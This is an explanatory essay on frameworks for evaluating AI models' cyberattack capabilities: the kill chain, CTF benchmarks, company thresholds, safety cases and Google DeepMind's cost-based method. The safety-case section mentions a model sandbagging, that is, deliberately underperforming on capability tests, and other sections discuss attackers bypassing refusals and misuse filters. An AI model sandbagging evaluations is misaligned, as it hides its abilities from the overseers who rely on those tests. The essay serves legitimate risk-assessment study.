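# Preparing for AGI-level cyber risk: the case for comprehensive AI cyber risk evaluation frameworks

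## How a cyberattack unfolds and what AI cyber tests measure

An AI cyber risk evaluation framework is a fixed procedure for judging how far an AI model could help someone attack computer systems. It specifies which threats to consider, which tests to run on the model, how to interpret the scores and what to do about them. AI companies use these frameworks when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test new models, often before release, to report on their risks.

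Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. AGI-level cyber risk is the risk from such a system's ability to attack computers. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that existing tests were too ad hoc to guide defenders as models advanced towards AGI, and proposed a framework covering the whole course of an attack. Researchers disagree about how much preparation AGI-level cyber risk warrants and, more basically, about what a score on a cyber test shows.

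### The seven stages of an intrusion

The standard account of an intrusion comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides intrusions into seven stages. It borrows the "kill chain" of US military doctrine, a sequence in which a failure at any step interrupts the whole. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) applied the same stages to the theft of card data from the US retailer Target in late 2013. The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside experts, so some details remain unconfirmed.

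*Reconnaissance* means choosing and studying a target. The attackers may have needed little more than web searches, since Target's public pages carried information for its suppliers. One supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing. *Weaponization* means packing malicious software into something that will run it on the victim's machine, in this case probably a PDF or an Office document. *Delivery* means sending it to the victim. Infected emails reached Fazio at least two months before the theft began.

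*Exploitation* is when the attackers' code runs, either because a program has a flaw or because someone opened a malicious file. At Fazio the code may have recorded passwords, and a stolen login let the attackers into Target's network. *Installation* gives attackers a lasting presence. It is unclear from public reports how they got from a billing account to the cash registers, but by 30 November most registers carried software that copied card details as they passed through memory. *Command and control* is the channel attackers use to direct the machines they have taken over. They updated their software on one Target server twice in the first days of December, which implies that they could communicate with it from outside the network. The final stage is *actions on objectives*. Over two weeks the attackers removed 11 gigabytes of data, and Target later confirmed that some 40 million card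 accounts had been exposed.

The real attack did not follow the model neatly, because the intruders had to break into a supplier before they could break into Target. The chain is still useful to defenders because, as Hutchins and colleagues pointed out, an attacker must get through every stage, so blocking any one of them stops that attempt. Target had several such chances. Its detection system raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed the software that carried data out, but its security team did not react. The supplier, Fazio, used a free anti-malware product that did not monitor in real time. Hutchins and colleagues expected persistent groups to come back after being blocked, but each return reveals more about the attackers' tools and forces them to make costly changes.

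Many attacks exploit a vulnerability, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a weakness in a system, application or network that someone could exploit or misuse. An exploit is a tool, usually a piece of software, that takes advantage of the weakness. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists at the time of the attack. NIST's definition of a zero-day attack also covers hardware and firmware. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, but many attacks don't need one. The malware on Target's cash registers was a version of a product sold in criminal forums for around $2,000. A director at the security company McAfee called it unsophisticated, though a Homeland Security official considered it sophisticated.

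The kill chain's seven stages are too coarse to show a defender what to look for, even when the defender knows that an intruder has reached installation. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, supplies that detail. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, place it midway between broad models such as the kill chain and databases of individual exploits. Its tactics are an attacker's short-term goals, such as gaining initial access or stealing credentials, and its techniques are the ways to achieve them. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate networks.

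Most entries in the ATT&CK catalogue come from publicly reported incidents, so it reflects what attackers actually do but lags behind new kinds of attack. MITRE added a tactic for destroying or disrupting systems only in 2019, when targeted ransomware was already on the rise. A test built on ATT&CK covers what human attackers have already done, and it could miss something that a much more capable system would be the first to try.

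### Five kinds of test

The simplest test of a model's cyber ability is a set of questions, often multiple-choice, which is easy to run and mark. Rodriguez and colleagues note that it is hard to write questions that a model cannot answer from memory and that still resemble an attacker's work. A high score shows that the model has the relevant facts, but the test doesn't measure whether it can use them on a live machine over many steps.

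In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model does have to act. Testers hide a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable computer, and the model passes if it finds the string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that his institute chose this format early because a computer can do the grading, which matters when testers have only a short time with a new model before its release. Public CTF competitions also let testers compare the model with humans, since hundreds of people may have attempted the same puzzle. But those people post their solutions online, so the solutions may end up in a model's training data. The result is also only a pass or fail, so testers need checkpoints or logs to distinguish a model that failed at the last step from one that made no progress.

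Ghanem's more serious complaint was that the challenges are unrealistic. The typical challenge runs on Linux servers in a small network where every machine can connect to every other. It has few false trails and rarely a defender. Much real intrusion work is slow exploration, which puzzle designers leave out because it would bore human players, but an AI's ability to persist at tedious work may be an advantage there.

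A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Ghanem wanted ranges with several operating systems, firewalls between machines, realistic monitoring and clues scattered across the network. He also wanted to measure effects such as whether the model got data out or escaped detection, not only whether it found a particular string. Such ranges are scarce, partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. At the time of his talk, AISI's ranges assumed the attacker was already inside, so they did not test the initial break-in, which at Target relied on emails and passwords. Later ranges, which models began to complete in 2026, differ in size and in how actively they are defended.

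Unlike these tests, an uplift study includes human attackers. It compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI system, ideally with participants randomly assigned to the two groups. Uplift is the difference in performance. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) included such a study alongside its automated tests. This design comes closest to measuring whether a model helps an attacker, but it is slow and needs many participants, who are laboratory volunteers rather than criminals with months to spend. The results also become outdated quickly because they apply to only one model and one set of tools.

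Forecasting studies ask experts to estimate effects that no one can test directly, such as how much a given model would cut the cost of an attack or raise the number of attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put such questions to nine cybersecurity experts in two rounds with a discussion in between, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the tasks got harder. Forecasts can estimate harm itself, which CTF scores don't measure, but they remain judgements and are least firm for the most capable systems.

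### Elicitation and the number of runs

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through better instructions, software tools and a larger computing budget. Some testers use a simple program that passes the model's commands to a machine and returns the output, while others add specialised tools, several cooperating models or human feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed their model 30 commands per challenge, so a solution that took 40 would have counted as a failure. Ghanem explained that experts at AISI also work through hard tasks with a model, giving it hints to see how much help it needs.

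Success in a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that solves a challenge whose answer it cannot have memorised has the ability being tested. Failure shows only that this set-up did not bring the ability out, and an attacker with better tools and more time might still get the model to succeed.

Test results are also uncertain because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If it succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, the observed success rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. The method used to calculate this interval would capture the true rate in at least 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test. With 20 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%. Even if a model fails all 10 of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 30%. Small sets of tasks create the same uncertainty. The Google DeepMind model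 solved 1 of 12 hard challenges, and if those 12 represent hard challenges in general, the interval for its success rate on them is from below 1% to 38%.

More runs narrow this interval, but they don't correct for poor elicitation. Even a hundred runs with bad tools would only give a precise estimate of how the model performs with those tools, rather than of what it is capable of.

### Capability and risk

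Suppose now that testers have measured a capability well. They still do not know the risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises the many papers that present a solved task as direct evidence of risk, when risk assessment in other fields also asks how often harmful events occur and how bad they are. In its simplest form the relation is:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

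Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If an AI system helps them make 200 attempts a year with an 8% chance each, the two increases multiply, and the expected harm more than triples to $32 million. The uplift is the difference, $22 million a year.

A test score does not directly measure the number of attempted attacks, their chance of success or the harm per success. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to attack and can get hold of the model. Safeguards can change that number without changing the model's capability. The harm per success depends on the victim, for example on whether it keeps backups. The chance of success is the closest of the three to a test score, but it depends on all the stages of the attack, so a model that solves 60% of its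 CTF challenges does not give an attacker a 60% chance of breaking into a company.

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at six of the seven stages and a 10% chance at exploitation (these figures are invented too). If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all seven is about 5%. A model that raises the chance of success at exploitation to 90% increases the overall chance to about 48%, while one that raises delivery from 90% to 99% increases it to just under 6%. How much a gain in skill helps an attacker depends on which stage it improves, and an average score over many puzzles hides this.

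Murray and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They add that a developer who never estimates risk cannot say how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the safeguard is enough. This objection is fair, but capability tests are still needed. A developer can run them before release, while data on harm come afterwards, and Murray and colleagues themselves use test scores as an input to their estimates. The formula also does not distinguish frequent, smaller losses from rare, very large ones. An expected harm of $10 million a year could mean five ordinary-sized thefts every year or a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster, and few governments would prepare for both in the same way.

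### Three routes to harm

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three ways in which advanced AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks. Capability uplift lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, both by bringing in new attackers and by improving the odds of those who would otherwise fail. Throughput uplift lets existing attackers work faster and on a larger scale, so harm can grow even if individual attempts are no better than before. Autonomy means that a system does the reconnaissance, deceives people or moves through a network on its own, so the number of attempts no longer depends on the supply of human labour. In the extreme case, an attack could happen without any person having decided on it.

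An uplift study tests the first route directly. CTF challenges and ranges, in which the model works alone, provide more information about autonomy. A success rate reveals little about throughput, so testers who care about it also have to record the time and cost of each attempt.

An AGI-level system would open all three routes at once. It would only need to match skilled human hackers, not outdo the best ones, at every stage, including the planning and the tedious work in between, and to run in many copies. A system could meet that standard in cyber work but not in other fields, so the risk could arrive before full AGI. In February 2025, Ghanem said his institute hardly saw attackers using autonomous agents in the wild, if at all, but the October 2026 edition of MITRE's ATT&CK has new entries for AI-enabled techniques and for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

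## 2023–2024: Company thresholds and the first cyber tests

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic judged that its current model, Claude 2, did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but that the next generation might. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set out in advance what the company would do in that case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and reported that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed ones.

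### Why the tests have to trigger early

The companies committed in advance because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI cited hardened security as one measure that needs "adequate lead time", and Anthropic thought protecting a much more capable model from theft by states could take years of planning. A developer that starts this work only after finding a model dangerous must either halt until the work is done or continue without protection.

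Developers also test only at intervals, and models keep improving between tests. A test therefore has to detect a level of ability below the dangerous one, by a margin larger than the progress a model can make before the next test. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer.

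Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, it first passes the warning test at 10 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before that, at 9.9 units, and it fails. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 39.6 units, and the model passes about a third below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, using tests that a model would pass at least sixfold short of the threshold. On the same figures, its second test could come as late as 59.4 units, just below the dangerous level.

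How much time a buffer in effective compute gives a developer depends on how fast the developer scales up its models. The promise to stop if safeguards are not ready therefore matters more than the exact size of the buffer.

The argument also assumes that tests detect the ability in question and that ability grows mainly through training, but either assumption could be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective way to prompt a model and then forecast that the risk will reach the highest cyber level within six months. Both companies responded by promising to test models with the best methods they knew for drawing out their abilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

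### The first cyber thresholds

Anthropic had no threshold specific to cyberattacks. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a theft on the scale of the Target breach would have been far below the threshold. Cyberattacks counted as one form of misuse, but the company started with biological weapons and left the cyber threat models for later. The think tank IAPS compared company policies with government guidance in *Responsible Scaling*, which points out that the model card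 for Claude 3, a later model, did include a separate cyber evaluation with its own ASL-3 threshold.

If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic would have to protect it well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic would pause training if that protection was not ready. It would also not release the model until leading experts had tried and failed to get the model's help with catastrophic misuse in fields including cybersecurity.

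OpenAI gave cybersecurity its own risk scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model at Medium makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they need to turn a known exploit into an attack. A model reaches High if it can, without human help, find and demonstrate valuable exploits against hardened targets, meaning systems with current patches, tight configuration and defensive software. It also reaches High if it can carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy. OpenAI set the High threshold there because attackers can already buy weaker exploits cheaply, but exploits against hardened targets are scarce, and a model that supplied them would help attackers of many skill levels.

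OpenAI rated each model with and without safeguards. It would release only models that rated Medium or lower with safeguards, and keep developing only those that rated High or lower. OpenAI could therefore still release a model that rated High without safeguards if refusals, monitoring or restricted access lowered its rating to Medium or below.

Google DeepMind defined two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "cyber autonomy" if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. People with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but automation would make them cheaper and possible at scale. A model reaches "cyber enablement" if it enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The company's commitment is looser than Anthropic's pause. If a model passed the warning tests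 before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as devising more precise tests.

The thresholds cover different routes to harm. Google DeepMind's enablement level concerns capability uplift, while its autonomy level and OpenAI's Medium mostly concern throughput. A shared weakness is that none of the three documents ties a cyber threshold to a test score. OpenAI published a sample scorecard that listed possible cyber tests, including a hacking contest with and without ChatGPT, but it printed "X%" in place of results and called its threshold estimates speculative. Anthropic did give a numerical rule for self-replication, which a model met by succeeding at half the tasks at least once in ten tries. IAPS objected that such a boundary is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. In 2024, a developer that ran every available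 cyber test would still have had to judge for itself whether a threshold had been crossed.

The companies have since rewritten all three policies. Google DeepMind (2025) kept the early-warning tests, and in April 2026 the company added a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with notes on the ASLs in an appendix.

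### The first test suites

Meta released the first of its CyberSecEval test suites in December 2023. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. They measured how often the models suggested insecure code to programmers and how often they complied with requests for help with an attack. According to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), the suite had 1,000 attack requests, 100 for each of ten categories drawn from ATT&CK. A language model judged whether each answer would help an attacker. About 94% of the answers it flagged were malicious, and it caught 84% of the malicious ones. Models with stronger coding skills suggested insecure code more often and complied with more of the attack requests.

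Compliance depends on whether a model refuses as well as on what it can do, so a developer can lower the score by training the model to refuse, without changing what it could do for someone who gets around the refusals. Meta's two later versions, both from 2024, came closer to measuring ability by adding tests such as exploiting flaws in short pieces of code and, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the uplift study with human participants.

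*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. It graded difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Each model had one attempt per challenge, with at most 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges, 7 of the 40 (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 5. Without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. With so few challenges and such small differences between models, the ranking could easily have been different.

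The Stanford team also measured partial progress by breaking each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contained the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of the challenges without hints but answered 46.8% of the smaller questions, more than any other model. Scores on these questions are useful for early warning because they can rise before a model solves any of the harder challenges.

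Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind had worked on the same problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, published in March 2024. Their suite focused on autonomous agents, models that work through a task by taking actions. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) write in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the researchers explored ways to measure how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed, and collected experts' forecasts of future capabilities. Dragan and colleagues considered the models of the time incapable of posing the severe risks covered by the company's framework.

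Later models have overtaken the low scores of 2023 and 2024. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own CTF exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The exercise differs from Cybench, so the scores are not directly comparable. The rise took three months, the same interval at which Anthropic and Google DeepMind had planned to check for progress from fine-tuning. By then, OpenAI was preparing as though each new model might reach High.

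### A safety case built on inability

Even when a model scored low, someone still had to explain why that meant it was safe to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the steps of that argument for cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already rely on safety cases.

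The template sets out an inability argument, that the model could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Developers already mostly relied on this argument, often without stating it. Zhang and colleagues used a version of it when they published their hacking agent. They argued that agents could not yet complete difficult tasks, though they expected this to change.

Goemans and colleagues begin with the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split this into one claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and another about novel ones. Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they have to rely on monitoring and a plan to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur faster than monitoring can catch it and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw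 a product. The plan also fails for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

For conventional attacks, the developer chooses a set of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The developer needs to test only the easiest combinations. If the model cannot help a weak attacker with a basic attack, the authors argue, it is unlikely to cause serious concern elsewhere. That inference is open to doubt, because an expert can make good use of an unreliable assistant that would only mislead a beginner. OpenAI's Medium level covers such help to experts.

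The template works through one branch in detail, in which a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The attacker has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

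Testers cannot attack a real power company, so they use proxy tasks, whose results should predict success in the real activity. Here the proxies are two sets of CTF challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Some of the challenges could come from Cybench. To set a baseline, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform on the same challenges with only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% and apprentices 35% (these figures are invented).

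The testers then evaluate the model as a chat assistant used by non-experts and as an agent working either alone or with some guidance from a person. They test agents because an attacker with some technical skill could build one and get more out of it than out of a conversation. If the best score in any setting is 20%, the non-expert has improved but remains below the apprentice's 35%. To conclude that the model does not lift the attacker to a higher tier, the developer must also show that the testers elicited the model's full ability and that the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

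This conclusion depends on at least six premises: the choice of risk model, the choice of tasks, the baselines, the evaluation settings, the score and the quality of elicitation. Goemans and colleagues treat each premise as true or false, but suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. A developer who is 95% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 74% confident that all six hold.

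Tiers can also hide an increase in harm. In the example, the non-expert's score doubles from 10% to 20% and the safety case still succeeds. If the chance of success in real attacks doubled too, so would the expected harm. The template also does not cover an attacker who stays in the same tier but attacks ten times as often. The paper lists the scale and frequency of attacks among the problems for future work.

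As models improve, the first premise to fail is that the model scores below the apprentice's 35%, because each better model gets closer to that score. The testers may also have chosen poor tasks or baselines, but that flaw would have been there from the start. Once a model scores 45%, more careful testing will not save the claim, and better elicitation would probably raise the score further. The developer could then make a claim about a higher tier, arguing that the model turns non-experts into apprentices but does not turn apprentices into anything more dangerous. It would have to explain why turning non-experts into apprentices is acceptable, and the next model might disprove the new claim as well.

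Eventually the developer needs a different kind of argument, and Goemans and colleagues mention two. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the ability but claims that safeguards prevent anyone from using it for harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do otherwise. For misuse by outsiders, control is the more natural replacement, and CTF scores no longer help much. The developer has to show that refusals and misuse filters withstand determined attempts to bypass them, that restricted access keeps attackers out, and that nobody can steal the model.

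The company frameworks already made this change at their thresholds. Below High, OpenAI could rely on a model's inability, while above it the release decision depended on the rating with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's options for stronger safeguards included a safety case for the safeguards, which a red team (a group that plays the attacker) would test before deployment. Neither replacement argument works well for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Anthropic warned that an ASL-3 model might be unable to pass its red-team tests if the developer released the weights.

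### What the tests still missed at the end of 2024

The tests available at the end of 2024 could not show whether a model had crossed the cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's enablement level concerned attacks that require skill across the whole kill chain, and OpenAI's High level included complete operations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a typical CTF challenge tests a single skill in a self-contained puzzle. A model might solve many such puzzles without being able to link the stages of an attack, or fail the hardest ones and still help an attacker with easier tasks.

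Even the puzzle scores were hard to trust because solutions were public. Zhang and colleagues cite a team that tested a Claude 3 model on challenges from a student-run competition at New York University. The model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The later challenges may have been harder, but memorised solutions are an obvious possible explanation. The Stanford team chose recent challenges to reduce this problem, and nearly all the successful runs were on challenges newer than the model's training data. This protection is temporary because developers train later models on newer data.

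Elicitation was also weak. The Cybench agent was limited to 15 steps and could look back only at its last three exchanges, which would hamper anyone on a long task. In a further experiment, the researchers allowed three attempts and gave the models the smaller questions as hints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then solved 17.5% of the challenges with the standard tools and 27.5% with a more flexible terminal, including one that had taken the fastest human team about two hours. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the new terminal. Testing every model with the same set-up will therefore underestimate some of them.

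Finally, the tests had no defenders, so they could not show whether a model would have been detected. In Cybench, a model works from one machine against servers that hold the challenge, and nobody watches for an intruder or tries to stop one. This gap affected the lower thresholds as well as the higher ones, because OpenAI had listed staying undetected and reacting to defences among the key tasks at its Medium level.

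## Spring 2025: Google DeepMind's case for testing the whole attack

At the start of 2025, developers had thresholds for dangerous cyber ability and a growing number of security puzzles for testing models, but no agreed way to tell from a puzzle score whether a model had reached a threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed one in March, based on the attacker's costs. They argued that models are dangerous mainly because they make attacks cheaper, so testers should identify the expensive parts of an attack and check whether a model can do them.

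### The argument from cost

The argument has three premises:

1. Existing cyber tests are ad hoc. They concentrate on some stages of an attack and skip others, and the scores do not tell defenders what to protect first.
2. The stages of an attack differ greatly in cost. A few of them, the bottlenecks, take most of the attacker's time, money or skill, which limits who can attack and how often.
3. The main danger from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require experts.

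Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that tests should cover the whole attack chain, focus on the bottlenecks and show how much a model lowers the attacker's costs.

The complaint about existing tests was largely fair, since benchmarks such as Cybench included no defenders. Rodriguez and colleagues found that researchers had focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and had done little work on evasion (hiding from detection) and persistence (keeping access to a machine over time).

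The Target breach shows why it matters which stage of an attack a model makes easier. The cash-register malware was cheap to buy, so a model that wrote it for free would have saved the attackers very little. They might have saved far more with a model that got them from a supplier's billing account to the registers.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about a collapse in attack costs. On this view, a model can be dangerous without doing anything new, because experts are scarce and a model that only matches them can be copied. The claim covers both amateurs who become able to afford a sophisticated attack and professionals who can afford ten times as many. But attackers also worry about arrest, and thieves have to turn stolen data into money. Where these are the main limits, a cheaper attack chain changes little. Lower costs are a reason to expect more attempts, but they aren't enough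 to predict how many more.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to an inflation index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of typical household goods over time. Their basket holds typical cyberattacks, and the price of each is what an attacker must spend to get through its stages. This suits preparation for AGI because the index could show attacks gradually getting cheaper while no model can yet complete one alone, a change that a pass-or-fail test would not detect.

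The analogy also brings in a familiar weakness of price indices, since a fixed basket doesn't account for buyers switching to whatever has become cheap. Suppose the basket holds seven attacks that cost $10,000 each, and a new model cuts the cost of one of them to $1,000. The average price falls by 13%, but an attacker who is free to choose now pays 90% less. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt this way and promise to keep updating the basket. But an update would come after the attackers had switched, so such an index should report the cost of its cheapest attack alongside the average.

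### From a basket of attacks to a cost score

The method has four stages. The evaluator chooses the basket, finds the bottlenecks in each attack, tests a model on the skills those bottlenecks require, and turns the results into a cost differential score, the difference between what an attack costs with the model and without it. Phishing, in which the attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious file or link, shows how the stages fit together and where there are gaps between them.

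To fill the basket, the team went through more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The attempts took place in 20 countries, according to Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. From these records the team drew up seven archetypes:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware and worms
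- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a website's input fields
- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page
- zero-day attacks

Each archetype had to be relevant today and likely to matter more as AI advances. Phishing qualified because it was one of the main ways into a network and AI could write convincing messages tailored to each victim.

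The seven archetypes overlap, so an index of their costs could count the same saving twice. Phishing is a way into a system, malware is a tool, and SQL injection exploits one kind of flaw. The Target breach would fit two of the archetypes, because it began with infected emails and ended with malware on cash registers. If a model made malware cheaper, the cost of attacks in both archetypes might fall.

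To find the bottlenecks, the team combined data from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches, with experts' estimates of what each stage of an attack costs. They identified three bottlenecks in phishing: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it. They expected AI to speed up the research and make the messages harder to recognise as malicious. The main costs of a zero-day attack are discovering an unknown flaw and building a reliable exploit for it. A model could therefore make phishing much cheaper without reducing the cost of zero-day attacks.

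The tests relevant to phishing are those on information gathering and malware development. The most important step in phishing is getting a person to believe the message, and the capture-the-flag format doesn't test this. Rodriguez and colleagues list cross-site scripting and man-in-the-middle attacks among the techniques for the delivery stage, but no technique that involves deceiving anyone. Their tests could show that a model researches a victim well and builds a working attachment, but finding out whether the victim would open it would take a study with human participants.

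The cost score is the hardest stage to carry out. In an invented example, a phishing attack costs $20,000, of which reconnaissance takes $4,000, weaponization $5,000, delivery $1,000 and the other four stages $10,000. A model that cuts reconnaissance costs by three quarters and weaponization costs by a fifth saves $4,000, or 20%. If its better-written messages also raise the attack's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the cost per *successful* attack falls by 60%, from $400,000 to $160,000, and a score that counted only spending per attempt would miss most of that change.

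It is also unclear how to convert a solve rate into a cost saving, because the same rate could mean a large saving at one stage of an attack and none at another. Suppose a stage costs $1,000 by hand, and a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten at $10 per attempt. If failures are obvious, the attacker can repeat the attempt until it works and pay about $100. If an expert has to spend $200 checking each attempt, the stage costs about $2,100, more than twice the cost of doing it by hand. A failed attempt at evasion may also alert the defender.

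Rodriguez and colleagues did not publish figures that settle this. Their results are solve rates, and their appendix on bottlenecks describes AI's possible effects in words. For costs they provide a heat map, which shades each stage of an attack by how much current models might reduce its cost, without giving figures. It covers six of the archetypes but not cross-site scripting. The map shows where the team expected savings, but readers cannot check the estimates or compare them with those for a later model.

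### What defenders were supposed to gain

Part of the first premise was that test scores were of little use to defenders, so the framework has to be more useful to them. Its simplest use is to compare a model's results with an organisation's defences at each stage of an attack and look for stages where the model is strong and the defences are weak. A company that learned models were getting good at evasion might spend more on detecting intruders already inside its network.

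Developers could use the same results to choose safeguards. Google DeepMind's procedure is to build safeguards, such as misuse filters or training the model to refuse, against a particular capability, and then to assess them in a safety case that considers how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Developers can compare very different safeguards by measuring how much work each adds to an attack. For example, a filter that attackers can get around in an hour adds an hour's work, while one that takes a specialist two weeks to get around may make the model not worth using.

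Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed to improve adversary emulation, in which a friendly team imitates a known group of attackers to find out whether an organisation would notice them. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored group that uses deception to get into the networks of NGOs, media organisations, academics and activists. An emulation team would start from the group's known methods, check at which stages attackers already use AI, and use AI itself wherever the tests show that it lowers costs. This could work without exact cost figures, because the team only needs to know at which stages to add AI.

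### The trial on Gemini 2.0 Flash

The team tried the tests on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. The 50 challenges came from work with Pattern Labs, an outside company, and were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. Others tested whether it could evade detection software, and a third group required it to reach a broader objective in a simulated network. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools, and could then use its 30 commands.

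The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges, which experts had sorted into four levels of difficulty. It solved both of the "strawman" tasks, which only check that it can follow instructions, and 4 of the 8 easy ones, which a practitioner with limited experience could solve. It solved 4 of the 28 medium challenges, which take several steps, and 1 of the 12 hard ones, which are difficult even for experienced practitioners.

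A challenge counted as solved even if the model succeeded only occasionally. The team ran 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge, and 209 (16%) succeeded. The model succeeded in 10% of its attempts at the one hard challenge it solved. Expert ratings of difficulty predicted the model's reliability only roughly. Its highest success rate on any challenge above strawman level was 66%, on a medium challenge that involved a known flaw in a web server package.

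The team also reported solve rates by skill. If each challenge belongs to one skill only, just one set of counts fits both these rates and the total of 11 out of 50:

| Skill | Reported rate | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and attribution) | 40% | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 0.3% to 48% |
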